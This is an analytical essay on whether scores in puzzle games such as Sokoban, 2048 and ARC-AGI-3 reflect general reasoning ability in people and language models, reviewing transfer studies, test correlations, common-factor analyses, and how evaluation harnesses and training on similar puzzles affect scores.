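Transfer is improvement on one task that results from practice on another. Hu and colleagues tested for it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained one copy on simple Sokoban levels and another on a reduced version of Tetris, a game in which the player arranges falling pieces into full rows. They tested both copies on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks.

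| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
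| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Practicing Sokoban improved the model's performance on other tasks. Its score nearly doubled on the easier version of Tetris and more than tripled on two-dimensional Blocksworld. It also got better at online shopping, which doesn't involve moving boxes around walls.

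However, the model's score on two-dimensional Blocksworld rose by 20.5 points, more than its score on the kind of Sokoban board it had practised, while its score on the text version of Blocksworld did not rise. This would be odd if the model had become better at planning. It may have learned to read grids, or to give valid answers one turn at a time. Hu and colleagues used the same style of instructions in the tests as in training, which would have rewarded this kind of learning. They could check this by training another copy of the model on a grid task that takes no planning and seeing whether it improves as much.

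The other results show that the transfer was limited. The model already did well at school mathematics, so a change of half a point there means little. Its score on database queries fell by 7.5 points, even though it had plenty of room to improve.

Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on both 2048 and Sokoban. They first explored possible futures in the actual games and turned the results into short explanations of why one move was better than another. The model learned from these explanations, then practised with reinforcement learning.

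After the first stage, the model placed 0.72 boxes per level on Sokoban levels it had not seen, up from 0.39. When the researchers dropped the word "push" from the commands, so that the model gave only a direction, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.52. With new symbols on the map, it rose from 0.56 to 0.67. All three versions required the same reasoning, but the improvement was three to four times as large in the version the model had practised. Some of what it had learned was evidently tied to details unrelated to planning.

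Training on many games, as in *Game2Player*, may transfer more widely than training on one. That wider transfer could still reflect skill at games in general, so improvement on tasks other than games would be stronger evidence of a general ability.

Practice at a game seems to do little to improve people's other abilities. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of training in chess, music and short-term memory tasks. It found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits to other abilities, and that the benefit almost disappeared when researchers compared the training with another engaging activity. *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) reached a similar conclusion. Sokoban and 2048 could be exceptions, but there is no obvious reason why they would improve other abilities more than chess does.

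A game can measure a general ability even if practising it does not improve performance on other tasks. A person who memorises the letters on an optician's chart will get a higher score without seeing any better, but the chart is still a good test of eyesight for everyone else. Similarly, practising Sokoban may raise a person's score without improving their reasoning, while a first attempt still depends on how well they reason. The lack of transfer shows that scores after practice can overstate a general ability. To learn whether first attempts reflect such an ability, researchers have to compare them with the same people's performance on other tasks.

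### What the same score means in different players

Defenders of the other views can accept all these facts about solvers and still deny that each game measures only skill at that game. Their main reply is that the same score means different things for a specialised program and for a player new to the game. FESS solves a level because Shoham and Schaeffer worked out in advance what matters in Sokoban, whereas a person who has just learned the rules has to work it out during the test.

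The existence of programs that solve Sokoban does not settle whether the game measures only skill at Sokoban, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 adults who have never played Sokoban attempt a level, and 50 of them are good reasoners by some independent standard. If 40 of the good reasoners and 10 of the others solve it, a person who solves it has an 80% chance (40 out of 50) of being a good reasoner, compared with 50% before the test. FESS would solve the level too, but this does not change the calculation, because FESS was not one of the 100 people.

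The argument from narrow programs therefore shows only that a high score does not guarantee general ability. A score can still be good evidence of that ability. However, the example used in this reply assumes, without showing, that good reasoners solve more levels. If they did not, a beginner's score would be no more informative than a solver program's.

Language models fall between the beginner and the solver. Nobody designed them for Sokoban or 2048, but their training data may include text about both games, and developers can train them on either one. After both stages of training, the small model of Yu and colleagues averaged 4,504 points in standard 2048, slightly more than the 4,040 of OpenAI's much more widely capable GPT-5. On a three-by-three board, the small model, which had not been trained on that size, averaged 464 points and GPT-5 averaged 1,184.

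A tester who used only the standard board would have ranked the small model first. The results on the smaller board suggest that much of the small model's standard-board score came from skill at the version it had practised, and that GPT-5's skill was less narrow. These results are not conclusive, because 2048 scores vary a lot and OpenAI has not said how much of the game GPT-5 saw in training. A developer could also train a model on boards of every size, and it would pass this check but still be able to play only 2048.

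## Do puzzle-game scores go together with other abilities?

The example of the 100 adults assumed that better reasoners solve more Sokoban levels. Psychologists can check this by giving the same people a game and some ability tests, then calculating the correlations between their scores. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means neither helps predict the other. If a game measures only skill at that game, its scores should have correlations near 0 with scores on tasks that look nothing like it.

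### Sokoban scores and reasoning tests

In *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* (2025), psychologists in China turned Sokoban into a test of 20 levels, ordered from easy to hard. Players had one attempt at each level and could not undo moves. They received one score for the share of levels they solved and another, which the psychologists called planning, for the share of their time on a level that they spent before the first push.

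In the first trial, 981 students from primary school to university took the test, and older students did better on both scores. Sokoban was then compared with other tests, each time in a separate group of college students.

| Other test | Students | Correlation with levels solved | Correlation with planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning) | 36 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Memory for digits and letters | 82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
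| GeneticsLab, using knowledge | 106 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

In Raven's matrices, students see a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and pick the pattern that completes it. In GeneticsLab, they experiment to find out how genes change an invented creature, then use what they learned to produce a creature with certain features. Good Sokoban players tended to be better at using this knowledge, but neither Sokoban score correlated reliably with finding out how the genes worked. This makes sense, because Sokoban players know the rules from the start.

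The correlation of 0.47 with Raven's matrices is moderate. If both scores follow a bell curve, a student in the top half at Sokoban has about a 66% chance of being in the top half at reasoning, compared with 80% in the invented example. With only 36 students, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.17 to 0.69, which would put the chance between 55% and 74%. The correlation may also be higher among people in general, who differ more in reasoning ability than college students do.

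Raven's matrices are also visual puzzles on a grid, so a talent for reading grids could help with both Raven's and Sokoban. The memory tests are better evidence that Sokoban requires something besides this talent, because an examiner read the digits and letters aloud, but the correlation is weak (0.25).

The planning score is hard to interpret because it also depends on how long a player takes after the first push. Suppose two students both think for 20 seconds before their first push. One finishes the level in another 20 seconds and scores 0.5, while the other needs another 60 seconds and scores 0.25.

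The psychologists also tried to predict the exam marks of 393 school students from their Sokoban scores, after taking account of gender and scores on a reasoning test. The Sokoban scores improved the prediction in only one of three year groups, where they accounted for another 5% of the variation in marks. The number of levels solved had no effect of its own in any year group. These results are consistent with Sokoban measuring a general capacity, because if it measures the same ability as the reasoning test, it should add little to a prediction that already uses that test.

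### Why correlations between latent factors are higher

Studies of other video games have reported correlations as high as 0.93 with intelligence tests. The highest figures are usually correlations between latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model infers from what several scores have in common.

In *Can we create a measure of fluid intelligence using Puzzle Creator*, Foroughi, Serraino and colleagues (2016) built a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. The test used 15 rooms in Portal 2, a game where players get through rooms by opening linked portals. Among 35 people who had played Portal 2 before, test scores had a correlation of 0.65 with scores on Raven's matrices. In a second study, 100 people, some of whom did not play video games, took the Portal test and two matrix tests. The raw correlations between Portal and matrix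 scores were about 0.62, and the correlation between the latent factors was 0.78.

Measurement error explains most of this gap. A careless slip or a lucky guess changes a score without changing the ability behind it, and such accidents weaken the correlation between two tests:

```
raw correlation = correlation without error
                  × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)
```

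Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error. The Portal test in the second study had a reliability of 0.76. If the matrix tests had a reliability of 0.87, as Raven's matrices did in the Sokoban study, a raw correlation of 0.62 would be 0.62 / √(0.76 × 0.87), or about 0.76, without measurement error. The same correction raises Sokoban's correlation with Raven's matrices from 0.47 to about 0.56.

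A latent factor based on several games also leaves out the skills specific to each game. Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligence and video games*, gave 134 students six ability tests and ten games, including puzzles, shooting games and sports games. The latent factor for the games correlated at 0.79 with the latent factor for the tests. But single games correlated at between 0.19 and 0.60 with a test of abstract reasoning.

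These figures are compatible. Suppose that each game correlates at 0.6 with the games' common factor, each test correlates at 0.7 with the tests' common factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.79. A single game and a single test should correlate at only 0.6 × 0.79 × 0.7 = 0.33, while total scores on ten such games and six such tests would correlate at about 0.67. The correlation between the factors therefore overstates how well any one game, such as Sokoban, would work as a test.

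The 0.93 figure comes from an earlier study by Quiroga's team (2015), which used brain-training games. These games resemble ability tests, so the high correlation is less surprising. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the later figure was lower partly because the tests covered a narrower range of abilities and the games may have been less complex.

In the 2019 study, scores on Hook and Rail Maze had the highest correlations with abstract reasoning, at 0.60 and 0.55. Quiroga and colleagues point out that nothing on the screen changes while players think, so they have time to compare possible moves. The same is true of Sokoban and 2048.

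However, a model with one common factor did not fit the ten games well until the researchers added links between Hook and Rail Maze and between Hook and another puzzle, Blek. Hook shared something with each of these two games that it did not share with all ten. Sokoban could likewise depend partly on a puzzle skill narrower than general intelligence but broader than skill at one game.

### What to expect from a single game

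*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 807 correlations between game scores and scores on standard cognitive tests, from studies of more than 6,100 adults. The average correlation was 0.30, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error. Correlations were no stronger for games that researchers intended as tests of mental ability than for other games. Even the corrected average is far below the 0.79 that Quiroga and colleagues found, partly because correcting for measurement error does not remove the effect of skills specific to each game.

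Quiroga's ten games did not include 2048, but the average correlation is a reasonable first guess for it. Because 2048's tiles appear at random, the correlation would depend on how many games each person plays. Suppose that one game of 2048 has a reliability of 0.3, an ability test has a reliability of 0.74, and the two would correlate at 0.45 if both were measured without error. The score from one game would then correlate with the test at 0.21, and the average score over 20 games at 0.37. A study in which everyone played 2048 once could easily miss a real connection with reasoning.

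Practice can also change how strongly game scores correlate with intelligence test scores. Quiroga and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which the correlation for Space Fortress, a shooting game, rose from 0.28 to 0.68 over several sessions. A 1992 study of Tetris found a small rise, from 0.36 to 0.41. First scores may depend heavily on how familiar people are with the controls, while later scores also reflect how well they have learned the game. So a first attempt is not always the best measure of reasoning, although practice can teach tricks that have little to do with reasoning.

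Psychologists can also build an ordinary ability test inside a game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Minecraft can be used in assessment* (2022) describes a study in which 129 Australian children aged 10 to 12 took tests of reasoning and spatial ability in Minecraft, a building game, as well as tests on paper. A high correlation between the two kinds of test would show that the game format does little to distort the measurement, but not that good Minecraft players reason well, because the children were solving test problems instead of playing the usual game. The format can still matter to an individual, as it did for one student with autism who enjoyed the Minecraft tests but had found paper tests difficult to complete.

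### Whether planning is one ability

Researchers often describe Sokoban as a test of planning. That description would be more useful if people who plan well in one task also plan well in others. Cunningham, Bavelier and Green (2025) tested whether they do, using 67 students and four small games that require looking ahead, in *Evaluating planning through play*. The students played each game for 12 minutes, and their score was the highest level they completed.

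Grabbot was the closest of the four games to Sokoban. The player moves blocks onto marked squares, but can pull as well as push them. Grabbot scores had correlations of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31 with scores on the other three games, and between -0.10 and 0.16 with scores on three established planning tests. In an earlier analysis of these students, the same researchers had found that the planning tests also correlated poorly with one another.

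The strongest correlation between two of the planning games was 0.42, but scores in both also correlated with scores in a quick-reaction game that required no planning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suspect that those two games depend largely on speed. They consider Grabbot and Factory Balls, a game about painting balls in the right order, more promising measures of planning.

The four games had weak correlations with fluid intelligence at best, ranging from -0.11 to 0.20 for Grabbot. With 67 students, a result of 0.20 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so it doesn't conflict with the average of 0.30 across many studies. The more serious problem is that different planning tests give conflicting results. If they don't identify the same people as good planners, we can't predict what else a good Sokoban player will do well just because Sokoban is called a planning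 test.

What makes a puzzle difficult may vary less between types of puzzle than who is good at it. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues analysed 85,919 games that 2,258 people played on a website of logic puzzles, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper (*Self-directed gameplay reveals common and divergent patterns in human problem-solving*). The complexity of the smaller problems within a puzzle predicted people's speed and accuracy across types of puzzle. Most players avoided the complex problems, even when solving them would have revealed more about the rest of the puzzle, but the fastest players avoided them less.

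If Sokoban works the same way, a small level where the boxes get in each other's way may be harder for people than a large level where they can deal with the boxes one at a time. Ranking levels by their number of positions, which matters for blind search, could therefore produce a poor scale of difficulty for people.

### Language models' scores on Sokoban and 2048

Hu and colleagues looked for similar connections in eight language models from 2024 and 2025 by comparing the models' rankings in several games with their rankings on 20 other tests. The Sokoban ranking agreed most closely with the rankings in mathematics and programming, while the 2048 ranking agreed with those on pattern-recognition tests.

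The researchers then tried to predict how the models ranked on each game from their results on tests of language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and programming. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.25 for 2048. There are good reasons to doubt both parts of the face-value interpretation, which is that Sokoban measures abilities that are useful elsewhere and 2048 measures something quite separate.

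The prediction formula had six numbers to adjust, five weights and a constant, and only eight models to fit. In an ordinary fit of this kind, five columns of random numbers would reach 0.93 or higher about 30% of the time. Hu and colleagues' weights were all zero or positive, which suggests that they did not allow negative weights. That restriction would make a close fit by chance less likely, but eight models is still a small sample. A more convincing test would be to predict the rankings of models not used in the fit.

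The low figure for 2048 is difficult to reconcile with the models' own scores. These are the results with the researchers' harness:

| Model | Sokoban score | 2048 score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.0 | 128.0 |
| o4-mini | 5.3 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 117.3 |
| o1 | 2.3 | 128.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 113.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 106.0 |
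| Random moves | 0 | 100.4 |

The eight models rank in much the same order on both games (correlation 0.79). If the results on other tests really predict the Sokoban ranking almost perfectly, they should predict the 2048 ranking fairly well too. The figure of 0.25 may therefore result more from how the researchers fitted the formula than from 2048 itself.

Much of the pattern could arise because the top five models reason at length before answering and the bottom three do not. Models that reason at length also tend to do better at mathematics and programming, so the eight models may provide little more than a comparison between two groups. That comparison is relevant, because reasoning at length may well be a general ability, but it cannot show whether a better Sokoban player within either group is also better at other tasks.

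Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) also studied eight models in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, using word and dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle. Models with better working memory did better at the games, but working memory did not reliably correlate with scores on two large sets of exam-style questions. Planning ability correlated more closely with scores on the questions than with scores on the games. People who choose games to test planning would expect the opposite, although the result may not apply to puzzles like Sokoban.

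### A common factor among language models

Studies with more models than Hu's have found strong correlations between AI tests, and *AI Cartography* (2026) calls it naive to assume that each test measures a separate ability, as ranking lists usually do. These studies mostly use written questions and programming problems, so they are only indirect evidence about Sokoban and 2048.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They reduced their sample from 3,862 models on a public website to 591, because many were slight variations of one another and would get similar scores. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). For mental tests in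 people, the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern, although they disagree about whether one factor is enough. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three related factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) each found one.

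| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% of the variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One main component with 90% of the variation |

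In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable with this figure or with one another, because each depends partly on the number of tests. With five tests, the largest component would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the scores were uncorrelated.

Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models become more specialised. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months, and 64% after that. But the last figure comes from only four models, too few, he acknowledges, to confirm a change.

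He also subtracted the common component from the scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the common factor, but most of the effect is arithmetic. Subtracting a model's overall level leaves scores that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test must be below it on others. Even without specialisation, five tests would have an average remaining correlation of about -0.25.

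### What a common factor could mean

Language models' scores on different tasks could rise together because developers with more money can train larger models on more text and give more attention to each kind of task. The correlation wouldn't show that the tasks depend on the same ability. Similarly, large hospitals may have both better surgeons and better food than small ones because they have more money, even though surgery and cooking are different skills.

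Differences in model size alone could make scores on different tests correlate about as strongly as they do in people, without any single ability behind them. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If two tests each had a correlation of 0.70 with size and had nothing else in common, their scores would have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, about the average between mental tests in people.

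The average of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's sample is higher than this, so the number of parameters may not be the whole explanation. Krakauer names two other possible causes, either of which could raise scores on many tests at once. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers try to improve their results on well-known tests.

He also checked whether the common factor only reflected progress over time, since later models tended to do better on every test. After he removed the trend with release date, the main component still accounted for 77% of the variation on five tests, down from 90%. A model that scored well for its release date on one test usually did so on the others. This shows that progress over time doesn't fully explain the factor, but differences in budget still could, because models released in the same month can have very different budgets.

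Alternatively, the factor may reflect learned knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their models showed intelligence or what they call achievement. A model trained on more text should do better on tests of law, medicine and history, and these scores would rise together even if the model were no better at an unfamiliar puzzle. New Sokoban levels would be useful in such studies because their solutions cannot be in a model's training data.

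Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Spearman thought a single mental energy caused the correlations between tests. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on a sample of many separate processes, and that two tests would correlate whenever their samples overlapped. Others have suggested that abilities help one another to develop, as when a child with a good memory learns more words and then finds it easier to learn from books. All three explanations predict the positive manifold, so finding it does not show which is right.

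Even if the human factor did reflect one ability, the same tests might not measure that ability in machines. People differ in how well they remember a list of digits, and in the Chinese study their scores on this test correlated weakly with their Sokoban scores. Ordinary computer programs would all get full marks, so their scores on it couldn't correlate with anything. Correlations between tests also differ between kinds of machine, and were far weaker among the game-playing programs that Hernández-Orallo analysed than among the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied.

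Researchers could test whether Sokoban and 2048 measure something general in language models by giving several hundred models both games and a varied set of other tests. They could then compare models of similar size and training cost. If the models that did better at Sokoban also did better at unrelated tasks, differences in resources would be a much less likely explanation for the correlation.

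A Sokoban score could help predict how well a model will do at other work, even if the two were correlated only because the score reflected how much the developer had spent on training. But the prediction would probably fail for a model whose developer had trained it on the game, as Yu and colleagues did with their small model.

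## What AI scores show about the game and about its presentation

Training on a game can make a model's score higher than its general ability warrants, and poor presentation can make it lower. A person playing Sokoban sees a picture that stays on the screen and remembers their plan between moves. A language model may misread a screenshot of the puzzle, and its harness may delete its plan after every move. A tester can check whether a low score reflects weak problem solving or the presentation by changing the harness while keeping the model and the puzzle the same.

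### Sokoban and 2048 with a different harness

In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested o3, a model that OpenAI released that April, on Sokoban and 2048 with and without assistance. In the unassisted version, o3 saw a screenshot of the board. In the assisted version, it instead received a text table of what was where and a memory of its earlier play. With assistance, its Sokoban score rose from 2 to 8, but its 2048 score stayed at about 128, compared with 100 for random moves.

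The difference between the games makes sense. A Sokoban player who is wrong about where one wall is may plan a push that is impossible or makes the puzzle unsolvable, and a good plan has to stay valid for many moves. A 2048 board has only sixteen cells, and a player can choose a reasonable slide from the current board alone.

Three of the eight models that Hu and colleagues compared still scored 0 on Sokoban with the better harness, so the presentation was not their only obstacle. These results are from 2025, and all of these models are now old.

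In January 2026, Monti and colleagues tried to isolate long-range planning in SokoBench by varying only the length of its one-box corridors. The reasoning models they tested did steadily worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The team took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far ahead such models can plan.

Their second set-up, in which a conventional program did the planning, gives a reason to doubt that. Any such program can solve a corridor at once if the model describes it correctly, yet scores improved only modestly. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have come from the model describing the level wrongly or misusing the tools, and a model that miscounts the squares in a corridor will also fail when it plans for itself.

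Later models did better on harder levels, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved fewer levels than the best conventional planner in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5's 2048 scores were far below those of a solver from 2014. Another set of puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3, provides much more evidence about the models released in the second half of 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, in March 2026 and explained its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions are no advantage.

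Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Every game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine rules the player has already met, so someone who passes the first by luck tends to get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers tried to rely only on core knowledge, which they took to include simple physics such as falling and bouncing. They banned numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided games that resembled existing ones. 2048 would break the rule about numbers, and Sokoban is too well known to qualify.

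These limits make familiar ideas less useful but do not exclude them. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing. Both people and language models guessed some rules before seeing them in action, by comparing the game with things they already knew. The study suggests adding rules that contradict everyday experience, so that such guesses would fail.

The designers checked that games differed from each other by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels could be easier, and in one public game random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

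ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public. It keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

### What it means that people can solve every game

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play the candidate games, with ten people trying each game. They received no instructions and had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

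A game qualified if at least two of its ten players completed every level. ARC Prize therefore states that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten players failed, although at least six people solved many of the games.

### How the score compares an AI with people

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including any spent on finding out the rules. For each level that an AI completes, the calculation is

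```
level score = (actions of the baseline person / actions of the AI)²
```

Suppose ten people try a level and six complete it, in 12, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 50 actions. The baseline is the middle finisher's number of actions or, when the number of finishers is even, the higher of the middle two, so here it is 25. An AI that completes the level in 50 actions scores (25/50)² = 25%. If it took 100 actions, it would score about 6%. The tester stops the attempt after 125 actions, which is five times the baseline.

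The four people who did not finish have no effect on the baseline. If we scored the people by the same formula and capped scores at 100%, the six finishers would average 82%, but all ten people would average 49%. The real figures seem similar. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% is therefore roughly level with the average tester.

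Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. Players can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but a game's score is capped at 100%.

Quite different performances can produce the same total. A model would score 63% if it played 63% of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest, or if it completed every level of every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline person.

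The score counts only actions taken in the game, so trying moves blindly there lowers it. But a model can think for an hour before pressing a key, or blindly search thousands of possible moves in a copy of the game it keeps in its private reasoning, without losing points.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The next table combines figures from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. All scores are for the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists as the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long records of play.

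| Date, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but the score presumably comes from the adapter, since the model's standard score was 81.2%. ARC Prize also changed the standard test a little over the year. According to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it rewrote the instructions to make it clearer that models could carry notes forward, but did not retest six earlier models because of the cost.

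The scores at launch were close to zero. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of four of the 55 games and earning no other points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found three common problems in these two models from the spring. The models saw what an action did but did not work out the general rule behind it. They mistook a game for one they knew from training. They sometimes passed a level without learning anything that helped with the next one.

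All three look like weak reasoning, but the last could also happen because the harness erases the player's thoughts. The player may have understood the level and then lost the explanation.

### What OpenAI's two settings changed

GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so its 7.8% score on puzzle games surprised OpenAI's own researchers. They looked at records of its play and found that the harness caused much of the confusion.

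A reasoning model interprets the position and makes a plan in private notes before it acts. The harness deleted these notes after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief comments, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the record. One grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the record could hold at most 42 grids. On a level that takes 50 actions, the model would lose access to its first moves before it finished, perhaps including the experiment that showed what a key does.

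OpenAI changed two settings. One keeps the model's private notes from turn to turn, and the other summarizes the older part of a long record instead of cutting it off. With both in use, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

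Whether such settings are fair depends on what they add. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This seems right. People remember their thoughts between moves, so comparing a model with them is fairer when the model can too. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model can pick out what it will need later and write it down.

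The harness explains only part of the improvement over the year. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score still rose about eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Keeping the private notes may not be what helps most. TNW also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If the model writes few private notes at that setting, the harness has little to preserve. Some of the benefit may come from the better record of the game, or the model may have put its thinking into its visible replies.

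### Harnesses that turn the game into a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further and changed how the model approaches the game. Their harness, Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes a model write the rules of each game as a program. The model first groups squares into objects and selects which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts what each action will do, checks the predictions against what has happened so far, and corrects the code when the predictions are wrong.

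Suppose that the model presses a key and a red square moves up one row. It writes a program with the rule that this key moves red squares up. The next press does nothing, and a grey square lies directly above the red one. The model changes the rule so that grey squares block red ones, then checks that the program reproduces both observations. Once the program predicts everything correctly, the model can try hundreds of moves inside it and then make only those that work.

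This method suits the scoring formula, which doesn't count moves made inside the program. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game with a score below 80% and kept the better result. For the reruns, they used the stronger Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or gave Sol more reasoning effort.

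Scores on the public games are easy to inflate. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness that works well for some games may be useless for others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let the model examine its history with Python code. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

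ARC Prize concluded from the 97.1% score that the models could perceive the grids well enough. But code can find every red square in a grid and give its coordinates, so the harness may have made up for poor perception as well as poor memory. A version of the harness that kept a complete record but allowed no code would help separate these two effects.

Later models needed less of this help. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking positions and planning moves. Tufa Labs, a team in the 2026 competition, also found that hand-made tools could hurt performance more than they helped, according to ARC Prize. Engineers who tell a model to write the rules down as a program deserve some of the credit for its score, but the credit belongs to the model, or at least to its training, when it does something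 similar without being told.

### How far training on similar games weakens the evidence

ARC Prize believes that developers had already trained models on its earlier puzzles, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence includes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The puzzle consisted only of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

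A developer can prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. The developer can have the model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check its answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one may differ little from one the model has trained on. It would still be new to the model, but solving it would take much less generalisation. In Chollet's terms, the training would have increased the model's priors and reduced the generalisation difficulty.

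ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because most of the hidden games' rules do not appear in the public ones. But the grid, the colours, the keys, the levels and the restriction to core knowledge are public. A model trained on imitations of these games could learn to test each key once, look for the piece it controls, and expect later levels to combine earlier rules. These habits would help with almost any game in the set.

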